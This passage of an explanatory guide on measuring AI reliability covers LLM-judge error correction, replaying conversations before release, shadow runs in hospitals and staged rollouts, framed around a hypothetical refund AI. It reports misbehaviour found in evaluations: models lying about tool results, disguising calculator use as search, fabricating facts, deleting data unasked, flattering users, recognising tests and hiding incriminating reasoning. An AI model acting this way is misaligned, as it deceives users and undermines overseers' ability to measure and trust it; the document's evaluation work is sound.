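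### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced another approach, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. It doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity. It measures how far the grader's count is off in a random sample and applies that correction to the full count:

1. The grader labels all 50,000 requests and flags 4.54%.
2. Staff check 1,000 of them at random and find 20 failures (2.0%).
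3. In the same 1,000 requests, the grader flagged 45 (4.5%), made up of 16 real failures and 29 false alarms.
4. The grader's count was therefore too high by 2.5 points.
5. Subtracting 2.5 points from 4.54% gives an estimate of 2.04%.

The basic version treats every flag as a full failure, even though only about a third are real, and this adds noise. A later version, PPI++, gives the grader's labels a weight λ:

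estimate = human failure rate + λ × (flag rate in all cases − flag rate in the human sample)

PPI++ is the same as the basic method when λ = 1 and uses only the human labels when λ = 0. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard method can be in large samples. When machine labels far outnumber human ones, the best λ is close to the failure rate among flagged cases minus the rate among unflagged cases. For the refund desk, that's about 35% minus 0.4%, so each flag counts as roughly a third of a failure.

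Their variance formulas give these approximate margins for the refund desk, with 1,000 human checks and about 50,000 graded requests:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw share of flagged cases | 4.5% | ±0.18 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 2.0% | ±1.45 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 2.0% | ±1.14 |
| Human checks alone | 2.0% | ±0.87 |
| PPI++ | 2.0% | ±0.75 |

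Of the methods here, only PPI++ benefits from the grader, and the benefit is modest. Its estimate is as precise as one from about 1,360 human checks, so the grader saves staff about 360 checks.

The saving depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the grader's labels and the human ones (a different correlation from the one in the design effect). If people check *n* of *N* cases, Arawjo gives the equivalent number of human checks as n ÷ (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)). In Arawjo's simulations, a ρ² of 0.4 made each human label worth about 1.5 human labels without the grader, while below 0.2 the grader wasn't worth using. The refund desk's grader has a ρ² of only 0.27, even though its sensitivity and specificity look respectable.

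By the same formula, raising the grader's sensitivity from 80% to 95% would make the 1,000 human checks as informative as about 1,550 checks without the grader. Cutting its false alarm rate from 3% to 1% would help more, making them as informative as about 1,900.

Real AI judges can be too weak to help. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to predict human votes between three pairs of chatbots, and used about 40 to 50 human votes per pair to correct the judges' estimates. In three of the six combinations of judge and pair, the interval from the judge's raw verdicts missed the true win rate every time. Rogan-Gladen's 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which made them nearly useless. PPI++ narrowed them to 27 to 30 points. But the textbook formula gives intervals of about 23 to 26 points from the human votes alone, so the judges probably added nothing.

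Prediction-powered inference needs human labels from a random sample of the same cases, weighted if some cases were more likely to be picked. Reviewers also shouldn't choose the next case based on what they found in the last one. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work in this area assumes the sampling doesn't depend on earlier results, though newer methods relax this. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system or group, and warns developers not to tune the grader on the cases they use to correct it. Even rewording the grader's instructions after seeing where it disagrees with the human labels makes it seem more accurate than it is.

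Rogan-Gladen's one advantage is that it can still work when the failure rate changes after the human checks, which is the main reason Lee and colleagues prefer it. Suppose the refund AI's failure rate rises to 5% next month and the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The grader then flags 6.85% of requests. If the retailer reuses last month's human labels, basic prediction-powered inference subtracts last month's correction of 2.5 points and gives about 4.3%, while Rogan-Gladen gives 5%. If the retailer collects new human labels every month, PPI++ is the better choice.

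### Graders that treat two versions differently

Managers also use graders to compare systems, and a grader that usually agrees with people can still find differences that aren't real. Arawjo demonstrated this with 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics. Six language models scored the essays, and their average score showed "substantial agreement" with trained human raters by a common standard (a weighted kappa of 0.66). Tests on the models' scores found a highly significant difference in quality between topics, but the human scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference. The models had scored one topic more leniently and another slightly more strictly. Prediction-powered inference, with 30 human-scored essays per topic, removed the false finding.

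The same thing can happen between two versions of an AI system. Suppose the retailer upgrades its refund AI and the true failure rate stays at 2%, but the new version explains its wrong decisions more plausibly, so the grader catches only 50% of them instead of 80%. The share of cases it flags falls from 4.5% to 3.9%. If the retailer applies the Rogan-Gladen correction with the old sensitivity, the estimated failure rate falls from 2% to 1.2%, so the correction makes the false improvement look larger.

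In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) looked for this effect in 20 pairs of successive versions of a coding agent. Three language models judged the agents' fixes for 250 real software problems, and Li compared their verdicts with the results of the code's tests. In 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and version pair, the judge's errors differed detectably between the versions. In eight, the judge's verdicts indicated an upgrade that the test results couldn't establish. The judges accepted more of the failed fixes from more capable agents, so a judge may miss more failures as the system it checks improves.

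Correcting the new version's results with the old version's error rates raised the comparison's average error from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. A few faulty tests are unlikely to explain a gap that large, although software tests are imperfect too and Li has not yet had people review the fixes independently.

Li found a similar problem in customer service. One judge reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's scoring ignored. Li also tested whether reading the agent's final message made judges more likely to accept failed work, and found no effect.

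*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how wrong a comparison can be when the same correction for judge error is applied to two models. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judges' raw verdicts put Gemma about 12 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction, using the same estimates of sensitivity and specificity for both models, widened that gap to 33 points with one judge and 22 with another, and neither 95% interval included zero. Both judges were close to chance on Gemma's answers and noticeably better on Qwen's.

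Measuring the judge's errors separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the Rogan-Gladen intervals became too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranked the right model first but put that model's lead at 13 to 15 points, and most of the PPI++ intervals missed the true lead. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 for each model, with an interval, and making weaker claims when this value is low or differs between models.

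These differences arise partly because a judge may share the mistakes of the model it is grading. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given, and underrated more accurate models. It is therefore risky for the retailer to use the same model to decide refunds and to grade those decisions.

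The grader can change as well. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) had several judges score the same items twice. Even with the same version and settings, between about 3% and 38% of the items a judge ranked in its top 30% changed from one run to the next. A retailer can detect changes in its grader by regularly having it regrade a fixed set of cases that people have already checked. But those cases contain only old decisions, so regrading them can't reveal that the grader is missing new kinds of mistakes made by an upgraded refund AI.

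That requires people to check the new version's decisions. Li recommends giving both versions the same cases and having people label both sets of results. An automated grader may not save much of this work. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the grader's verdicts narrowed the interval for the difference between versions by only 5%. Two versions usually succeed and fail on many of the same tasks, so the comparison depends on the few where they differ, and a grader's mistakes on those can easily hide the difference.

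## Trying a system on real cases before its output is used

A retailer can test an AI on real refund requests while staff still make the actual decisions, so the AI's mistakes don't affect customers. In a replay, the AI decides past requests. In a shadow run, it decides live requests, and the software stores its decisions without using them.

| | Replay | Shadow run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What goes in | Past requests, with the data as they stood at the time | Today's requests, through the live data feeds |
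| What people compare | The AI's decisions with the staff's, and with outcomes already known | The AI's decisions with the staff's, and with outcomes as they arrive |
| Main advantage | Thousands of cases in a few hours, including slow outcomes | Current cases, file formats and software connections |
| What stays unknown | How customers and staff would have responded, and whether requests have changed since | How customers and staff would respond if the decisions took effect |

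In a replay, the AI should see only what staff knew when they decided. The file on the cracked kettle now includes the inspector's finding from day 10. An AI that reads it will approve the refund easily, but it won't have that help with live requests.

Staff decisions are also an unreliable standard for judging the AI. Suppose the AI is run on a past month's 50,000 requests and gets 1,000 wrong, including 500 that staff also got wrong. Staff got another 1,500 wrong that the AI gets right. The AI and staff therefore disagree on 2,000 requests, or 4%, and the AI is right in three-quarters of them. A manager who assumes that staff are always right will count every disagreement as an AI error and put its failure rate at 4%, twice the true figure.

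To find out which is better, people need to check only a random sample of the disagreements, without knowing which decisions are the system's. Measuring either failure rate also requires a sample of the 48,000 agreements, because they include the 500 shared mistakes.

Some of the AI's decisions can't be checked because nobody acted on them. When staff refused a refund, inspectors never saw the item, and when the AI would have asked for a photo, nobody knows whether the customer would have sent one.

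### Replaying ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI uses replay to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, and calls the method deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and remove the old reply and everything after it.
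2. Have the candidate model write a new reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before, using an automated audit.
4. Freeze the automated grader's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and measure how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on live conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories, from hateful content to lying about what a tool had returned. The forecasts cover only part of OpenAI's traffic because the researchers left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and some other data. The same graders produce both the forecast and the live rate, so the two can agree even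 if the graders are wrong.

The researchers first tested whether replay could predict if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. For nine categories, they could compare replay with an existing OpenAI test made up of difficult prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. Three model changes gave 27 comparisons, and in 13 of them the live rate changed at least 1.5-fold. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Replay was right in all five cases where the two methods differed. Three of those cases concerned extremism, where no model had failed any of the difficult prompts, so the existing test couldn't show a change.

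Counting only the rates that changed at least 1.5-fold makes replay look more useful than it would be to someone deciding on a release, who can't know beforehand which rates will change that much. Across all 27 comparisons, predictions from replay were right in 20 and those from the difficult prompts in 16.

### Forecasting the rate itself

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's own summary, gives a median error of 1.5-fold. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast is therefore about 15 or 7. But some errors were far larger, as these GPT-5.4 results show (all per 100,000 replies):

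| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser tool as a calculator while presenting the result as a search. Replay predicted that the rate of this behavior would fall by about 85%, but it more than tripled. Replay correctly predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools.

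The simplest alternative to replay is to assume that each rate will stay the same as it was with the last model. Replay was more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and there was no statistically significant overall gain (p = 0.66). Replay did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Assuming no change works well when most rates barely move, but it cannot predict an increase.

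These forecasts also warrant some caution. Williams and colleagues registered a first set before GPT-5.4's release, and it didn't significantly beat either alternative. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts before looking at the live results. These clearly beat the estimates from the difficult prompts (p = 0.006). The team then found and fixed a mistake that had made those estimates worse, and the advantage became less clear (p = 0.047). Because they made this correction after seeing the results, they don't treat the final figure as confirmation.

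Such forecasts are still useful because outsiders can hold a company to them. In its safety report on GPT-5.4, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its harassment policy, which implies about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. The researchers later measured 63 per 100,000.

### Why the forecasts missed

A forecast could be wrong because the simulation differed from the live product, or because people sent GPT-5.4 different messages from those they had sent GPT-5.2. To separate these causes, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own live conversations in simulation. The model and messages were the same, so any difference between the simulated and live results came from the simulation or from chance. To isolate the effect of the changed messages, they then compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies to the old messages with its simulated replies to the new ones.

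The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the problem was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the live product's, and they have since fixed this. That is encouraging because a company can repair its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. But these were successive versions of one chatbot, and a major new feature could change people's requests much more.

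The choice of past conversations matters too. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. The researchers sampled from a long period and now think the most recent conversations might have worked better. They can't be sure, because OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those weeks.

Agents are harder to replay because they take actions. A refund AI in a replay must not send real payments, but it needs a realistic response when it tries to send one. For coding agents, OpenAI uses a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. In one experiment, a judge model compared a real run with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, it wrongly chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code, a database of past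 tool responses and read-only access to network services. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Even a perfect replay misses failures too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. The automated audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it, and the researchers know of no other new misbehaviour in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. But GPT-5.1's calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study, so finding it was a fairly easy test.

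### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model detects that it is being tested, and it may then behave differently. A good score might therefore show only how the model behaves when it detects a test.

Replay should reduce this problem because the messages come from real users. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations and asked whether each came from live use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of live conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and 99% to 100% of those from conventional tests as tests. The conventional tests were often recognisable from their format, such as exam-style questions.

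A model that can recognize a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it. They found such thoughts in 0.12% of live conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones. In the conventional tests, the figure ranged from 0.8% to 76%.

A later replay of coding work matched live use less closely. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and Sol received 73. But Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness (suspicion that the task was a test) in 9.6% of the replayed tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. This may partly explain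 why Astra received fewer flags.

When OpenAI dropped every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. The 0.76% is an imperfect comparison because several models did the original work. OpenAI gives more weight to a test in which a judge model chose between real and simulated Astra runs and mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time.

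### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Regulators and independent researchers can't usually see users' private conversations with a company's AI. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT.

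Five OpenAI models wrote new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, and the researchers compared the rates of misbehavior in those replies with the rates in live use. For the three newest models, the estimates were off by less than a factor of three on average. In the main study, Williams and colleagues reported an average error of a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. Using WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

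Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error in forecasts of misaligned behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, although forecasts of concealed uncertainty got much worse. Forecasting the behaviour of agents is a bigger weakness. In six categories linked to tools and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished the work, errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains little of this work.

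Sheahan and Carroll also had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to judge the answers. The resulting ranking was almost identical to the one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, for the 11 models that had scores from both. The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They got nearly the same ranking with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. Outsiders can repeat the exercise with another company's judge, since they need only ordinary access to the models, but they can't check the forecasts against live rates unless the companies provide those rates.

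A retailer is better placed than these outsiders because it can replay its own past requests with several vendors' models before it buys one.

### Shadow runs in hospitals

A replay can miss faults in the live data feed. At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, researchers built a model that used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which had a blockage that would need surgery. On past cases, it had a 90% chance of ranking a randomly chosen blocked kidney above an unblocked one. In late 2020, they ran it on new patients and hid its predictions from the clinical team. The figure fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and the model classified every kidney as blocked (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022, *The silent trial*).

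The main problem was the image format. The model had learned from JPEGs, and the new images were PNGs. Saving them as JPEGs raised the figure to about 85%. The new patients were also younger, but adjusting for age and for which kidney was affected barely helped. The researchers then retrained the model and ran a second shadow run on 711 kidneys, in which the figure reached 91%. They found and fixed the fault before the model could influence any child's treatment, and a replay of the old JPEGs would not have revealed it.

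A shadow run can also help an organisation choose a system's settings. Seven NHS hospital trusts in Greater Manchester planned to use software that detects 124 kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays, and had to decide which findings would move an X-ray up the queue for a radiologist. If they chose too few, some patients with cancer would wait, but choosing too many would fill the urgent queue with healthy patients.

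Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) combined a shadow run with a replay in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. In June and July 2024 the software processed 13,802 X-rays requested by family doctors, and clinicians didn't see its output. The shadow run showed how many X-rays each setting would prioritise, but two months was too short to learn which patients had cancer. The researchers therefore also ran the software on older X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer.

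| Findings that trigger priority | Known cancers prioritised | Family doctors' X-rays prioritised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% |

A group of clinicians chose the list of 32 findings for live use. Compared with the shortest list, it caught 65 more of the 1,282 cancers and doubled the number of urgent X-rays. The longest list would have caught only 18 more and made well over a third of X-rays urgent. If 1% of the family doctors' patients had a visible cancer, as the researchers assumed, about one in 23 prioritised X-rays would show one.

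The 95.9% probably overstates how many cancers the software would catch in practice. The study included older X-rays only if the original report had noted an abnormality, so it left out cancers that radiologists had missed. The clinicians also chose the findings using the same data that produced the figure, and some of the study's authors worked for the software's supplier.

*TRIAGE*, a review of how to assess medical AI, warns that an accurate tool can still do harm if clinicians tire of its alerts or trust it too much. A shadow run can't detect either problem, because clinicians never see the output. The Manchester shadow run also couldn't show whether patients with cancer would be diagnosed sooner, or how much longer everyone else would wait once the software began reordering the queue.

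## Releasing in stages and deciding when to stop

A shadow run can't show how customers react to the AI's decisions, so eventually the retailer has to let some of those decisions take effect. It can limit the damage by starting with a few customers and adding more only after a check. Suppose the refund AI already handles all 50,000 requests a month with its 2% failure rate, and the retailer wants to replace it with a new version that did well in replay. The new version will in fact get 3% of live requests wrong, or 500 more a month, but nobody knows that yet. A staged rollout might look like this:

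| Who gets the new version | Requests a month | What the retailer compares | Minimum time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff, for their own orders | A few dozen | Each decision, payment and email with the policy | One week |
| 1% of customers | 500 | Crashes, wrong payments and rule breaches on the two versions | Two weeks |
| 10% of customers | 5,000 | The two versions' failure rates | 23 days, if people check every case |
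| 50% of customers | 25,000 | Rarer failures and slow outcomes, such as returned goods | One month |
| All customers | 50,000 | Results with those from earlier stages | The old version stays ready for another month |

Anyone on the refund desk can halt the rollout, because a mistaken halt delays a good version by only a few days, whereas a bad version would keep mishandling refunds while staff waited for permission to stop it. Only the manager can restart or expand the rollout. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) also calls for a named authority with the power to stop a release.

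Guidance for agent developers follows much the same order. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) includes one scheme that goes from replay to a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), then a canary release, an independent review and wider release, with criteria for rolling back. If the AI is replacing staff rather than an older version, the same rollout can measure whether it improves on their work by comparing its cases with theirs.

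### Keeping each customer on one version

The software should assign each customer, rather than each request, to a version. It can convert each customer ID into a fixed but effectively random number from 0 to 99. At the 1% stage, customers with the number 0 get the new version, and at the 10% stage, those with 0 to 9 do. Anyone who gets the new version stays on it as the rollout grows. A control group of the same size, such as the customers with 90 to 99 at the 10% stage, stays on the old version.

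If the software assigned each request separately, a customer refused by one version could ask again and get a refund from the other, and some customers would learn to keep asking. The retailer couldn't tell which version had caused a complaint or a repeat call, and the versions would look more alike than they are. Assigning each customer to one version avoids this, but the comparison then needs somewhat more cases, because one customer's requests tend to succeed or fail together.

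Both groups also have to be tested in the same weeks. If the retailer compared the new version in January with the old one in December, returned Christmas gifts would distort the result. Even a simultaneous comparison can mislead when the mix of cases is changing. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) warns that this shift may have corrupted the new version. A refund AI retrained on December's requests might outperform the old version in the first week of January but do badly in March.

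It also helps to release one change at a time, so that faults are easier to trace than they were in Claude Code.

### How large a fault each stage can reveal

Suppose the manager wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally good. The number of cases needed in each group, or arm, is roughly:

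n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.03, the required sample is 7.84 × 0.0487 ÷ 0.0001, or about 3,800 cases per arm. At 500 cases a month, the 1% stage would take over seven months to collect that many, while the 10% stage would take about 23 days.

Those times assume that someone works out the right answer in every case. Two arms of 3,800 make 7,600 cases, and staff who can check 1,000 a month would need over seven months however many customers had the new version. The retailer could count something cheaper instead, but then it needs more cases. This table uses the grader and the repeat-contact rates from the earlier examples:

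| What the retailer counts | Old version | New version | Cases per arm | Time at 10% | Time at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failures found by people | 2% | 3% | 3,800 | 23 days | 5 days |
| Flags from an automated grader | 4.5% | 5.3% | 12,400 | 2.5 months | 15 days |
| Repeat contacts within seven days | 10.6% | 10.9% | 167,000 | 33 months | 7 months |

The grader's row also assumes that it catches the same share of each version's mistakes, and Li's results suggest that this is often untrue.

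Small stages are much better at detecting large faults than slight ones. If the new version got 10% of requests wrong, about 135 checked cases per arm would be enough to detect it, and the 1% stage supplies that many in eight days. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a changed prompt 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours and rolling back if results get worse. At the refund desk, that would be about 80 to 330 requests, which is probably enough to reveal a badly broken release but probably not a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3%.

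Even the larger stages can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases has about a 5% chance of appearing among the 500 requests in a month at 1%. The chance is 39% in a month at 10% and 92% in a month at 50%. If the failure is a leak of customers' personal details, a first month at 1% without one is almost no reassurance, since the rule of three excludes only rates above 0.6%.

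Some faults also take time to appear, no matter how many customers have the new version. Microsoft waits between the phases of an update to Azure, its cloud computing service, and calls this wait "bake time". It reports that some faults emerge only after several days. At the refund desk, a customer wrongly refused a refund may wait weeks before disputing the charge with their bank.

Still, the stages limit the damage while the retailer finds out. In 23 days with 10% of customers using it, the new version makes about 38 more mistakes than the old one would have, compared with about 380 more if every customer had it.

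### Checking every day without raising more false alarms

Few managers will wait 23 days before looking at the results. Suppose the two versions are equally good, and the manager runs an ordinary significance test at the 5% level every evening and halts the rollout at the first significant difference. The chance of a false alarm during those 23 days is about one in four, because the measured difference fluctuates randomly and each test is another opportunity for it to reach significance. The manager may therefore halt the rollout over a difference that would no longer have been significant a week later.

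Testing more often raises the chance of a false alarm. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, simulated 100 comparisons between two identical versions, with up to 5,000 observations for each version. They ran each test after every new pair of observations. Two standard tests at the 5% level gave false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 comparisons. A sequential test, which limits the chance of a false alarm across all the repeated checks combined, gave none.

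The three researchers worked at Netflix, where developers had been repeating one-time tests in the hope of catching faults early. Their method works like this for the delay between pressing play and the video starting:

1. Assign one random group of users to the new version and another to a copy of the old one. Choose a limit on false alarms, α, and the largest difference that wouldn't matter, τ.
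2. After each new observation, calculate the share of videos that started within x milliseconds, for every value of x. This gives one curve per version.
3. Draw a band around each curve by adding and subtracting a margin ε, which depends on the number of observations so far, *n*.
4. If the new version's band lies entirely below the old version's at any x, stop and reject the new version, because too few of its videos start within that time.
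5. If the bands show that the new version's curve is nowhere more than τ below the old one's, stop and accept it. Otherwise keep collecting data.

The margin is:

ε = 0.85 × √( (ln ln(en) + 0.8 × ln(1612/a)) ÷ n )

Here *e* is about 2.718, and *a* is α/2 because the two curves share the limit on false alarms. The formula makes the band wide enough to contain the true curve at every *n* at once, with probability at least 1 − *a*. If the developer runs the test only once, the margin is √(ln(2/*a*) ÷ 2*n*). With α at 5% and 1,000 observations, the one-time margin is 4.7 percentage points and the sequential margin is 8.9. The sequential test needs about 3,650 observations to reach a margin of 4.7 points, because it allows the developer to look at the results at any time.

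The method compares whole curves because an average can hide a serious fault. A new version might start videos slightly faster for most people but much more slowly for those with poor connections.

In one real release, with α at 1%, the test detected longer delays after about 65 seconds. The median delay had risen by somewhere between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In another release, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device. The researchers applied the test to the time between successful video starts, and it detected the problem in about 11 seconds. They estimate that Netflix's existing tests would have taken 30 minutes or more.

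The refund desk couldn't use this test because it has far fewer cases and a much smaller difference to find. With 3,800 cases per arm, the bands would separate only if the failure rates differed by about nine percentage points. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 330,000 cases per arm. The desk needs a sequential test designed for yes-or-no outcomes.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses such a test to look for groups of cases where a model falls below a required standard. The test builds on a method Abraham Wald published in 1945. The refund desk's manager starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each checked decision by the new version. If a 2% failure rate is acceptable and 3% isn't, each failure multiplies the score by 0.03/0.02, or 1.5, and each sound decision multiplies it by 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. The manager halts the rollout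 if the score ever reaches 1/α, which is 20 when α is 5%.

If the true failure rate is 2%, the next case multiplies the score by 0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × (0.97/0.98) on average, which is exactly 1. The score therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a series of fair bets. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the manager checks the score.

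After 1,000 checked decisions, 20 failures would give a score of about 0.14, and 30 would give about 9. With 32 failures the score would be about 21, and the rollout would stop. If the new version really fails 3% of the time, the score reaches 20 after about 1,400 checked decisions on average. Staff who used all their 1,000 monthly checks on the new version would check that many in about six weeks.

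This test takes fewer cases than the two-arm comparison, mainly because it treats the old version's 2% as known. That assumption is also a weakness, because if customers start sending harder requests, both versions will make more mistakes and the increase will look like a fault in the new one. If the new version is good, the test never ends by itself, so the manager also needs to set a maximum number of cases.

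Other researchers have tried sequential tests on AI systems. *Who Drifted* (2026) compared ways of detecting changes in AI evaluation results, using 60 simulated streams from each of two datasets. An ordinary test repeated after every observation gave false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from the other. An older change detector kept false alarms under control but missed a subtle change. A sequential test similar to the refund desk's also kept false alarms under control, and it found every kind of change when it had enough checked cases. *E-valuator* (2025) applies sequential testing to verifiers, programs that check an agent's work. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes 2025 methods for monitoring AI in use, including one that responds only when performance gets worse.

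### Stopping rules and rollback

Some failures are too serious to wait for a statistical test. The refund desk could decide in advance to halt the rollout if a single leak of a customer's details is confirmed, or if the AI pays out more than twice the usual hourly total. Software can enforce the second rule even when nobody knows which refunds were wrong. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests similar automatic triggers, such as alerts for leaked data and for unusual patterns in the agent's tool use. At Microsoft, one process looks for faults in the hour before and after each Azure update, while another searches about 30 days of data for faults that develop more slowly. The system then continues or stops the update, based partly on how many customers a fault affects.

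The manager also needs a rule for expanding the release, because a version can pass every test the retailer runs and still be worse. GPT-4o's flattering update, for example, had done well in an A/B test with users. Lonkar's rule has two statistical parts. A new version must beat the current one by a preset margin on at least one main goal. It must also stay within a preset margin of a fixed reference version on every ability the organisation wants to protect.

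The reference has to stay fixed because small losses add up. Suppose the retailer accepts any upgrade whose failure rate is at most half a percentage point above the previous version's. Four upgrades could raise the failure rate from 2% to 4%, leaving the AI no better than the staff it replaced, even though every upgrade passed. Lonkar's guarantees are mathematical, and the only experiment so far is a simulation without a real agent.

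In a rollback, the retailer sends new requests to the old version again, which works only if the retailer has kept everything that version needs. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* lists prompts, runtime images (copies of the software environment), tools, permissions and approval policies among the things an organisation may need to track. The retailer should practise a rollback before the first stage, because it may find that the supplier has withdrawn the old model or that the new version has changed the format of the case notes.

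Lonkar stresses that a rollback restores the configuration but can't reverse actions the agent has already taken outside the system. If the retailer rolls back after 23 days at 10%, the new version will have made about 3,800 decisions, about 115 of them wrong. If 60% of those are wrong refusals, as in the earlier example, about 70 customers are still owed a refund. Staff can find them by rechecking the new version's refusals. The retailer probably won't recover the money it paid out by mistake.

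### How GOV.UK Chat grew

GOV.UK Chat answers questions using guidance from the UK government's website. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds it, expanded access over almost three years:

| When | Who could use it | What GDS found or checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Government staff, then a dozen users, then 1,000 invited users | Accuracy was too low for a government website |
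| From November 2024 | 10,136 users of a web version | Reviewers scored 1,084 of the answers to 23,838 questions |
| 2025, for four weeks | 641 users of the GOV.UK app | GDS reviewed answers to 1,338 of 2,670 questions |
| From 26 March 2026 | All app users, without publicity | Over 7,800 people asked more than 15,000 questions |
| From 14 May 2026 | All app users, with a public launch | GDS continued to monitor the answers |

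Real users revealed problems that internal tests could easily miss. The Government Digital Service (GDS) reported in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) that some people in the first trial dismissed the risk of mistakes because they trusted the government's website. In the web pilot, some users got no answer because their questions were too ambiguous, so the team had the chatbot ask for clarification. The later app pilot was much smaller than the web pilot. GDS capped it at 2,000 people and planned to remove their access afterwards, according to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the government's public record of the system.

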